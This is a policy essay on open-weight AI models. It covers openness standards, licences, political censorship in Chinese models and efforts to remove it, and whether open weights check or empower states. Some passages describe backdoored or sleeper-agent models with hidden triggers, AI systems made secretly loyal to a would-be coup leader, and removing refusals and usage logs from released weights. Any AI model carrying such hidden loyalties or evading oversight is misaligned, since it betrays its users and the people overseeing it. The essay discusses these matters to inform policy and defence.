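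If closed developers managed to stop it, open developers might need longer to reach each level but keep improving at the same pace. If the lag grew from Mozilla's 4.4 months to 12 and stayed there, the best closed models could handle tasks about 4.5 times as long as open ones could, up from 1.74 times. Alternatively, open models might improve more slowly from then on. If their time horizon doubled every 8 months while that of closed models doubled every 5.5, the ratio would also reach 4.5 after two years, but it would be above 11 after four. The newspaper could tolerate the longer delay for much of its work. With permanently slower progress, the most capable open models would eventually be too weak to compete with closed ones for any difficult job, and the claim that open weights weaken corporate monopoly would fail at the frontier.

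Models small enough for a workstation would be less affected at first, because their developers can distil large open models instead. DeepSeek did this in January 2025, using R1's answers to train smaller versions of Qwen and Llama. The supply of small models would continue as long as somebody published a good large model to distil.

Closed developers may be able to make distillation harder without a new law by restricting who can use their models, because distillation requires a model's answers. Anthropic and OpenAI have already limited some of their strongest models to selected partners. If that became normal, open developers could distill only the weaker models sold to the public.

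If open models relied heavily on copying closed models and took most of the closed developers' customers, those developers would have less money to train the models being copied. That still looks distant, given the large share of revenue that closed developers earn. The American committees' proposal to give domestic open-weight developers lawful access to frontier models would remove the legal risk of copying. However, the open-weight developers would then need continued permission from the government or from the companies they are supposed to compete with.

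## How much openness independence requires

The developer of the newspaper's next model will have chosen what it learned and which questions it refuses. According to the independence premise, the model still serves the newspaper once the file is on the newsroom's workstation. How far that is true depends on what the reporters want to do with the model and what its developer published along with the weights.

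### From running a model to rebuilding it

The French technology site Clubic lists six things a developer can publish: the weights, the code that runs the model, the code that trains and tests it, the code that prepares the data, a description of the data, and the training recipe with its logs and intermediate versions. The table shows what a user can do with these materials.

| Ability | Materials | Compute |
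|---|---|---|
| Run the model | Weights, code to run it, a licence that permits the use | A gaming card, for a small model |
| Change its behaviour | The same, plus examples of the behaviour wanted and a licence that permits changes | More than running it, far less than training it |
| Test what it does | The same as for running it | Depends on the number of tests |
| Find out why it does it | Training data or a detailed description of them, and the training code | Little for a search of the data, much more for experiments |
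| Rebuild it | All the data or close substitutes, all the code and settings | About as much as the original training run |

The newspaper can do the first three itself. For the other two it would depend on a university or another company.

### The Open Source AI Definition

The Open Source Initiative (OSI), which approves licences for open-source software, published version 1.0 of its Open Source AI Definition on 28 October 2024. People must be free to use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose, a list that derives from Stallman's four freedoms. They must also have the "preferred form" for modifying it, which has three parts:

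- **Parameters.** These are the weights and other settings.
- **Code.** The developer must publish all the source code for training and running the system, including the code that filtered the data.
- **Data information.** The developer must describe the training data in enough detail for a skilled person to build a "substantially equivalent" system. The description has to cover where all the data came from and how the developer selected, labelled and filtered them. It must also say where to get any data that are public or for sale.

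The OSI's definition does not require developers to publish their training data. Critics quoted in Techzine's *Open-source definition of AI is here, but data remains point of discussion* object that this makes a model harder to reproduce and less transparent and secure. The OSI answers that the law forbids developers to share some kinds of data. Under its compromise, a model trained on hospital records, which nobody should put online, could still qualify as open source. Such a model would not qualify as free under the Free Software Foundation's stricter standard.

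The compromise protects less well against tampering. Suppose a developer added 300 flattering articles about a minister to its training data and left them out of the description. Someone who followed the description might build a model without the bias and notice the difference, but only after paying for a training run. If the developer had published the data, a researcher could search it for the minister's name in an afternoon.

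Clubic also points out that the OSI does not certify models. Any list of models that meet the definition therefore reflects the judgment of whoever compiled it, and the newspaper has to decide whose judgment to trust.

### Open-washing

Open-washing means calling a model open while withholding rights or materials that the word implies. *Opening up ChatGPT* (Liesenfeld, Lopez and Dingemanse, 2023) assessed how open alternatives to ChatGPT were in their data, models, documentation and means of access. *Rethinking open source generative AI* (Liesenfeld and Dingemanse, 2024) assessed more than 45 systems on 14 dimensions and found that many supposedly open-source models were open-weight at best, and that many developers withheld information about their training data.

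Mozilla reviewed sixteen notable open releases in August 2026, and none came with the data recipe that the OSI's definition requires. Mozilla must have left out the Swiss public model that it praises in the same report for publishing everything.

Clubic found that 47 of the 68 ranked open-weight models with a known licence used Apache 2.0 or MIT, both approved by the Open Source Initiative (OSI). But the OSI's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* (2026) warns that an approved licence does not make a model open source. It argues that when developers withhold data and code, their decisions become the defaults for everyone who builds on the model.

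The EU's AI Act gives developers of open models little reason to release their full training data, because its exemption for these models requires only a summary.

### What Meta's licence limits

Meta took part in drafting the OSI's definition, but its Llama models do not meet it. The Llama 3.1 licence lets people use, copy, modify and share the model without paying. It then adds conditions:

- **Size.** A company with more than 700 million monthly users when the model came out needs separate permission, which Meta can refuse.
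- **Naming.** Anyone who distributes a model built with Llama must display the words "Built with Llama" and begin the new model's name with "Llama".
- **Use.** Users must follow Meta's acceptable-use policy. Among other things, it forbids processing sensitive personal information without the rights and consents that the law requires.
- **Lawsuits.** The licence ends for anyone who sues over a claim that Llama or its outputs infringe their intellectual property.
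- **Termination.** If a user breaks the terms, Meta can end the licence, and the user must then delete the model.

The size limit attracts the most criticism, but it would never affect a newspaper. The lawsuit clause might, because a newspaper that sued Meta for training Llama on its articles would lose the right to use Llama. The use policy could also cause trouble for reporters who have a ministry's leaked letters, since lawyers might disagree about whether the law lets reporters process the personal details in them.

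Meta can't remotely enforce its licence on an offline workstation, but a newspaper that may have to name its model in court can't easily ignore the terms. It could keep the model file and still lose the right to use it. Google's Gemma 3 licence also forbids certain uses and lets Google cut off access, according to Clubic, though Google released Gemma 4 under Apache 2.0 in April 2026.

Mistral restricts hosting instead. Companies need a commercial agreement with Mistral to sell access to Mistral Large 4 as a service. This gives Mistral some control over how many hosts a customer can choose from, though some may consider the requirement reasonable.

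### Political censorship in Chinese models

A model released under the most permissive licence can still have a government's preferences in its weights. Chinese rules in force since August 2023 require generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that undermines national unity. Services that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment before launch.

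In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each. When they asked in Chinese, the four Chinese models refused between 10% and 60% of the time, and the five others at most 2.8%. Some answers were false. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons technology. The gap between the Chinese models and the others was much smaller on 30 less sensitive questions, so weaker technology is unlikely to explain it. Pan and Xu caution that their comparison can't prove regulation caused it.

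In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled test. They wrote requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity and changed only the place names and the word for the government. Four Chinese models refused 86.1% of the requests when they concerned China, 24.0% when they concerned a foreign democracy and 28.5% when they concerned an invented place. Kimi, for example, gave detailed help with organising a petition in a Canadian city but refused the same help for Chinese cities.

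The models refused requests to organise people more often than requests to express an opinion, even when the organising would support the government. American models also refused more often when the subject was China, but much less often than Chinese models did (22.9%, compared with none for the foreign democracy).

These results suggest that the newspaper should consider which government its model's developer answers to. A Chinese model is a poor choice for investigating a ministry in Beijing, but a Canadian reporter investigating a ministry in Ottawa might have little trouble with it unless the contracts involve Chinese companies. She would be relying on the Chinese government's indifference to her story, which is weaker than the independence described in the premise but may be enough.

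Liu and colleagues could not tell whether the refusals came from the weights or from filters on the developers' services. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) notes that outsiders can tell the two apart when the weights are public, because they can run the model without the service, which they can't do with a closed model.

At least some of the censorship is in the weights. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) describes earlier research in which the censorship in DeepSeek's R1 persisted across languages and passed to models distilled from it. But distillation doesn't always pass it on. Albergotti (2026), in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*, reports that one DeepSeek model responded that there was no evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs, while a model distilled from it responded that the evidence showed they existed.

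A model's answers can also depend on the language of the question. In a test by the US government's CAISI, Kimi K2 Thinking's answers agreed with about 26% of Chinese Communist Party talking points when the questions were in Chinese and 7% when they were in English. A newspaper that tests a model only in English could miss most of the problem.

### Attempts to train it out

In early 2025 the American search company Perplexity tried to remove the censorship from R1. According to The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1*, the company identified about 300 censored topics and collected 40,000 user prompts that had triggered censored answers. It then trained the model on factual answers, but did not disclose exactly where they came from. In *R1 1776*, the page that accompanies the new model's weights, Perplexity says it tested the model on more than 1,000 examples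 to make sure it was uncensored, and that it reasoned as well as the original.

Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, tested a version with 70 billion weights. It refused ten groups of China-related topics when its weights were stored at 8 bits each, but none of those ten at full precision. Perplexity had tested the full-precision version but was running the 8-bit one on its service, and fixed the problem by 8 April 2025.

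The newspaper could easily make the same mistake. A model of that size takes up 140 GB at 16 bits per weight, so the reporters would have to quantise it heavily to use it. They would need to test the exact file they planned to run, since a developer's results for the original might not apply to the quantised version.

Other methods change the internal activity of the network instead of retraining the network. In *Refusal Steering* (2025), one such method cut a Qwen model's refusals on politically sensitive questions from 92% to 24%. Two smaller models, with 4 billion weights each, still refused about a third of the questions.

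Ending refusals doesn't necessarily make a model's answers honest. In *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, Frank (2026) removed the activity associated with political sensitivity from four models. Three then answered accurately, but the fourth often substituted the wrong historical events. In one model family, Frank found that refusals had fallen from 25% to zero over three generations, while an AI judge's rating of how closely the answers followed the party line had risen to the maximum. Counting only refusals would have made this change look like an improvement. Frank used only a few dozen questions, and AI judges are unreliable on fine distinctions, so the exact ratings deserve little weight.

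Ko (2026), in the preprint *Uncensored Is Not Unbiased*, found a similar problem on a machine like the newspaper's, with one gaming graphics card. Ju-Chun Ko is a member of Taiwan's parliament, so he has a political interest in the subject. He compared a Qwen model with an "uncensored" version that somebody else had edited to stop refusals. The edited model answered every question about the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown but still agreed that Taiwan is part of the People's Republic of China.

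Simple instructions worked better. Ko scored answers from −1, for Beijing's position, to +1, for Taiwan's constitutional position. When he put four sentences of instructions before each question, the edited Qwen scored between 0.93 and 0.97. This is an easy remedy for anyone who already knows about the bias, but the newspaper can't write instructions against a bias it hasn't noticed.

### Bias that nobody planted

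Ko also tested a model from the American company Nvidia on the statement that Taiwan is part of the People's Republic. The model's probability of agreeing was 91% when the statement was written in the simplified characters used in mainland China, 6% in the traditional characters used in Taiwan, and 3% in English. Statements about other countries showed no such gap. Nvidia said it had tested for unwanted bias only in English.

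The most likely explanation is the models' training data. Ko examined 740,000 Chinese web documents and found Beijing's terms for Taiwan 3.7 times as often in simplified Chinese text as in traditional. Fortune (2026) describes a study in *Nature* of how Chinese state media enter training data through CulturaX, a public dataset. The study suggests that the effects may extend beyond Chinese models, though it doesn't show that Beijing deliberately manipulated American ones. The researchers could examine CulturaX because anyone can download it.

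### Behaviour that tests may miss

The researchers in these studies knew which subjects to ask about. But a developer could plant behaviour that appears only after a rare cue, such as a particular name, and an outsider might do the same by getting poisoned text into the training data. The model would behave normally in every test that lacked the cue. Rager and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Hubinger and others, *Sleeper Agents*, which found that planted deceptive behaviour could persist through safety training.

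Ordinary testing is poor at finding rare behaviour. If a fault appears on one prompt in a million, testers who try 10,000 random prompts have about a 1% chance of seeing it. They would need about three million prompts for a 95% chance. A fault triggered by a deliberate cue could be even harder to find, because random prompts might never contain the cue.

Strange behaviour may also be an accident. Just Security reports that the security company CrowdStrike found R1 up to 50% more likely to write code with severe security flaws when the prompt mentioned subjects the Communist Party considers sensitive. That could be sabotage or a side effect of political training. Rager and colleagues say their own tests can't show whether a developer intended a behaviour without access to the training data.

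Researchers can also use published training data to measure how much a test misses. The developer of Tulu 3 published the model's safety training data, so Rager and colleagues knew which 36 topics the model was trained to refuse. Their search found about five-sixths of them. For most models, nobody outside the company could have calculated that figure.

The newspaper can partly protect itself by checking the model's work. If the model lists a payment on page 212, a reporter can read that page. Omissions are harder to catch. Suppose the model skipped 100 of the 40,000 pages without flagging them. If the reporters read 400 pages chosen at random, they would have a 63% chance of reading at least one of the skipped pages. If the model had skipped only ten pages, the chance would be about 10%.

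Running a second model from another developer would help more, because the reporters could focus on the pages where the two disagree. The models should share as little history as possible. Nvidia, for instance, reports in its model card that it used some training data generated with Chinese models.

### OLMo and Apertus

OLMo and Apertus come with their training data and code as well as their weights. Suppose the newspaper's model keeps describing critics of a building firm as extremists. With a weights-only release, the reporters could document the pattern and try to correct it by fine-tuning. With OLMo or Apertus, a researcher could also search the training data for the firm's name, and might find that most mentions came from the firm's own press releases. She could then train a small model without those documents to see whether the pattern disappeared.

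Publishing the data does not remove bias, and a dishonest developer could publish one dataset and train on another. Someone would have to repeat at least part of the training to be confident that the published data produced the weights. A university might manage this for the version of Apertus with 8 billion weights, but it could hardly do so for Kimi K3, which has 350 times as many, even if Moonshot published everything.

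The most capable open models come with the least information about how their developers made them, so if the newspaper wants a model that outsiders can examine well, it will usually have to accept a smaller and weaker one. It could instead use a strong model to search the archive and a documented one to check the passages that matter most.

### What each claim needs

Of the arguments for open weights, the argument that they prevent monopoly requires the least openness. A startup can compete with OpenAI using only published weights and a licence that allows it to modify the model and sell the result. Licence restrictions on hosting or on large companies hurt competition more than unpublished training data does. New developers who want to train their own models would benefit from the full training recipe if they could pay for the compute.

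To match institutions, citizens need weights they can fine-tune and test. When the reporters can check an answer against a document, a hidden bias in the model mostly wastes their time. It does more damage when they ask for a judgement, such as which of 300 officials to investigate first, because they have no document to check it against. For such judgements they need a second model for comparison, or a model whose training data outsiders have examined.

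The claim about authoritarian capture requires the most openness. If a government controls the developer, every free copy of the model can spread that government's preferences, so citizens need either full documentation or a developer the government doesn't control. Among capable models, an independent developer is currently easier to find than full documentation. But a reader in Shanghai who chose Nvidia's model to avoid Beijing's view of Taiwan would probably still get that view if she asked in simplified characters, and would do better to ask in English.

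## Whether open weights restrain states or equip them

A model free of Beijing's views would not in itself weaken the police in Shanghai. The advantage premise holds against a government only if privately held copies limit what officials can do. In *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, Stephen Casper gives the usual answer, that such models "diffuse power and influence". If many people hold capable models, no ruler or small group has exclusive use of them, and anyone who tries to exploit an advantage in AI will face opponents with similar models.

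### Exclusive access and coups

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, explains in detail why exclusive use could be dangerous. It considers future AI that surpasses the best human experts at skills such as weapons design, hacking and political strategy. Like Vitalik Buterin, Davidson and his co-authors fear that rulers will stop needing people who can refuse orders. They describe three ways in which AI could help a small group seize power:

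- A leader could replace these people with AI systems that obey only him.
- Someone who builds AI systems could make them secretly loyal to himself, and the loyalty might stay hidden until the army was using them.
- A few people could keep the strongest capabilities for themselves, and use them to develop weapons, break into military systems or find weak points in a constitution.

Open weights are mainly relevant to the third danger. Forethought argues that if everyone had these capabilities, "different actors could keep each other in check". But it expects access to narrow, because fewer developers will be able to afford frontier models and because executives or heads of state may demand unrestricted versions that employees and the public never get.

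This sounds like an argument for publishing weights, but Forethought's recommendations are more selective. It accepts that making every capability public would do the most to prevent exclusive access. It also thinks some capabilities are too dangerous for that, so it treats them differently:

| Capability | Who should have it, according to Forethought |
|---|---|
| Military research | A restricted group, overseen by several government bodies |
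| Hacking | First the people who secure critical systems, then others |
| AI research | The developer's employees and outside auditors |
| Strategy and general office work | The public, where possible |

AI abilities in strategy and office work are the best suited to open release. Forethought sees little risk of catastrophe from sharing them widely, except that extremely persuasive AI might be destabilising if everyone had it. Developers could release hacking ability after a delay. But a general-purpose model may have all these abilities in the same weights, so a developer can't easily release its strategic ability without its hacking ability. Anthropic mentions research on modular training as a promising way to make open-weight models safer, which might eventually help developers separate the two.

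Developers can make a capability public without releasing the weights, by offering it through a service that can keep records. Forethought wants AI systems to refuse to help with coups, and wants developers to log how people use the most dangerous capabilities and to protect any version that lacks guardrails. Someone with the weights can remove the refusals and run the model without logs.

Government contracts raise the same problem. Forethought hopes that AI companies will use their terms of service to restrict what officials may do, because a government can't rewrite them alone. But a government that downloads an open-weight model doesn't need the company's continued cooperation. When the model is closed, the company's power over its users, which Raffi Krikorian dislikes, is also a check on the state.

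The effect of open weights depends on who is trying to seize power. The head of a frontier laboratory, or a president who can give that laboratory orders, may already have a stronger model without guardrails, so an open-weight release would help their opponents more than it helps them. A colonel in a small country would gain much more, because a closed model would refuse his requests. Open release therefore looks most useful against the people Forethought fears most, provided the released model is anywhere near as capable as theirs.

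### State uses of open models

The best-known cases of states using open-weight models involve China. Reuters reported in November 2024 that Chinese researchers, some of them from the army's Academy of Military Science, had fine-tuned an early Llama model with 13 billion weights. They called the result ChatBIT and intended it to help gather intelligence and support operational decisions. The researchers did not say in their paper whether the army had put it into service. Meta said its terms prohibited such use, but it had no way to withdraw the model. A few days later Meta gave American defence agencies and their contractors permission to use Llama.

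OpenAI's threat report of February 2025 describes a surveillance tool whose developers used ChatGPT to debug its code and write sales pitches. According to the pitches, the tool searched Western social media for discussion of Chinese politics, including calls to protest about human rights, and sent reports to the Chinese authorities. OpenAI could not confirm that the authorities received them. The tool apparently ran on a version of Llama.

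OpenAI banned the accounts, but it discovered the tool only because the developers used a closed model for part of the work. If they had used open-weight models for everything, the public might never have heard of it. The number of known cases is therefore probably a poor guide to how often states use open-weight models.

*The Party's AI*, a December 2025 study by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), describes how Chinese police, courts and prisons use AI and how technology companies provide automated censorship. It also describes work on models that can monitor public opinion in minority languages such as Uyghur and Tibetan. The study is good evidence that the Chinese state uses AI for repression, but weaker evidence that the open release of models made the repression possible.

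### Whether the states needed them

China could probably have managed without the open release in each case. By 2024 several Chinese companies had language models as capable as an early Llama, and the army could have asked one of them for help. ChatBIT's small team may not have had the money or authority to arrange that, so Llama probably made the project quicker and cheaper. The surveillance tool mostly had to sort and summarise posts, which a Chinese model could also do. The systems in ASPI's study draw on Chinese companies and institutions that the government can direct whether or not anyone publishes weights.

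CSET had reached a mixed judgement before the first two cases became public. It noted that released models can weaken American chip controls because someone has already done the training. But it thought governments might find open models too unreliable for military or intelligence work, and might prefer to work with the developer of a closed model, which would give them more control over its training.

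In his July 2026 statement, Dario Amodei goes further, calling the openness of an authoritarian government's most powerful models "irrelevant" to his main fear. He is surely right about a secret model trained for an army. His point is less convincing for routine surveillance, because a government doesn't need the world's best model to read its citizens' messages.

The claim that a state could have managed without open weights is also easiest to make about China. A poorer government may have no AI company to command, and a foreign provider of a closed model could refuse to serve it or notice what it was doing. A free download might give that government capabilities it could not otherwise get.

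Suppose such a government already intercepts the messages of 10 million people, who each write 200 words a day, for a total of 2 billion words a day. If an official reads 250 words a minute for eight hours a day, the government needs nearly 17,000 officials to read everything. A workstation that processes 500 words a second can process about 43 million words a day, so 47 workstations could do the same job. At $5,000 each, they would cost $235,000.

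A small model would misunderstand jokes and flag many harmless people, but a government willing to question the innocent may not mind. The calculation also leaves out electricity, staff and the cost of intercepting the messages. Even so, the cost of reading them would no longer be much of an obstacle. Open weights would help a ruler like Buterin's distant emperor even if his government couldn't build a model itself.

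The three Chinese cases show how a country with its own AI industry uses open models, so they may understate how much open release helps governments without one. None of the cases involves a poorer state.

### Citizens' uses against governments

There appears to be no well-documented case in which citizens, journalists or an opposition group used an open-weight model to defeat, expose or restrain their own government. The example of the newspaper with 40,000 pages is invented. Reporters probably do use open models for transcription, translation and searching documents, but there is no clear public record of an investigation that depended on one.

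A few real cases come close to showing open weights restraining a state. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate an attack, but the attacker was another company's AI. Researchers and companies have used open weights to document Chinese censorship in models and remove some of it. This gave people better information about the models and a less censored one to use, but there is no sign that it changed any government's conduct.

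The absence of cases is only weak evidence that open models are useless to citizens. A reporter who uses an offline model to protect a source has good reason not to describe her methods, and articles seldom credit the software used to sort documents. Models that are good enough for this work and small enough to run on a gaming graphics card are also fairly new.

Still, defenders of open weights have good reason to publicise a success. Mozilla runs campaigns and surveys about open models, and Meta and Nvidia have spent heavily on building them. If a downloaded model had helped bring down a corrupt minister, one of them would probably have publicised it by now. So far there is more evidence that open weights equip states than that they restrain them, though the known state uses don't prove that open weights have added much to repression.

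### Resisting a surveillance state

A citizen living under an established surveillance state can use an open model to translate foreign news without sending her questions to a company that reports to the police. She can also use it to summarise banned books, organise testimony from prisoners' families or get legal advice that a domestic service would refuse to give.

These uses of open models protect a citizen's privacy and let her learn more, but they don't remove cameras or free prisoners. The state also has far more data about her than she has about it, and it has police who can act on what its models find. An open model may help a dissident group write better leaflets, but its members still have to distribute them.

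Forethought suggests that resistance could become even harder, because strikes and civil disobedience might stop working once AI systems can replace the people who take part.

Open weights seem unlikely to dislodge a government that already controls the police, the courts and the networks. At best, they make life under that government somewhat freer and help people keep records for a time when it is weaker.

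### Preventing a seizure of power

Open weights are more likely to help before anyone has seized power, because the people who could stop a coup still have power of their own. Courts can rule against the plotters, legislators can investigate them, and officers can refuse to move their troops. Forethought notes that coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. The defenders therefore need to notice the plot and persuade enough people to refuse to cooperate, which they can do without matching the plotters in everything.

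Capable AI could help people prevent a coup or carry one out. Forethought suggests that AI forecasters could estimate the risk of a coup and that AI advisers could recommend ways to reduce it. It also warns that if military officials all relied on one AI system for strategic advice, whoever controlled that system could make every copy recommend supporting a coup. An officer could get a second opinion from an independent developer's model, which might detect suspicious advice even if it were somewhat weaker than the first.

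Openness might also help outsiders find a secret loyalty in a system before the army deploys it. Forethought cites an experiment in which auditors with the training data found a model's hidden objective, while a team that could only question the model did not. This supports publishing training data or giving it to auditors more than it supports publishing weights alone.

Most people in a position to stop a coup could get AI without open weights. A parliament can sign a contract with a closed developer, and Forethought recommends giving trusted groups such as legislators, auditors and journalists the same access as a head of state. But a president planning to ignore an election could try to cut off parliament's AI, as the June 2026 order cut off Claude Fable 5. Parliament's lawyers could then lose access just when they most needed help, unless parliament had a recent open model running on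 its own machines.

Their model would probably be several months behind the president's. That lag might be tolerable at the current pace, but Forethought thinks progress could become much faster once AI can do all the research needed to improve AI. It cites an estimated 40% chance that better software alone would produce three years' worth of progress, at recent rates, in the first four months after that point.

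Mozilla's doubling time of 5.5 months gives a rough idea of what this would mean. With an ordinary four-month lag, the president's model could handle tasks about 1.7 times as long as parliament's could. With a lag equivalent to three years, the ratio would be:

2^(36 ÷ 5.5) ≈ 93

The president's model could then handle tasks about 93 times as long as the open model could, even though the open model was only four months old. That figure is very uncertain because it extends a recent trend well beyond the data. But it shows how a lag of a few months can hide a large gap in capability. Copies of the older model would do little to stop a group that had exclusive use of the new one.

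Forethought also gives reasons to expect less concentration. The compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance falls each year to about a third of what it was, so groups with less money can often match a frontier model one or two years later. More than twenty groups had trained models with near-frontier budgets since 2020, compared with four in the two decades before. Forethought considers these reasons weaker than the ones for concentration. They would matter most if progress stayed gradual, because someone plotting to seize power would then have only a modest lead, and last year's model might still give a parliament useful advice.

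Even if the weights were shared, the president would still have more computing power. Forethought cites OpenAI's o1, whose score on a difficult mathematics competition rose from about 20% to about 80% when it used more compute to answer. Forethought therefore recommends rules against misuse when everyone can use the same model but only a few people have enough compute to get the best results from it. A parliament that wanted an independent AI adviser would need to buy the machines and test the model before a crisis, and keep the machines and model in a building that the president's guards do not control.
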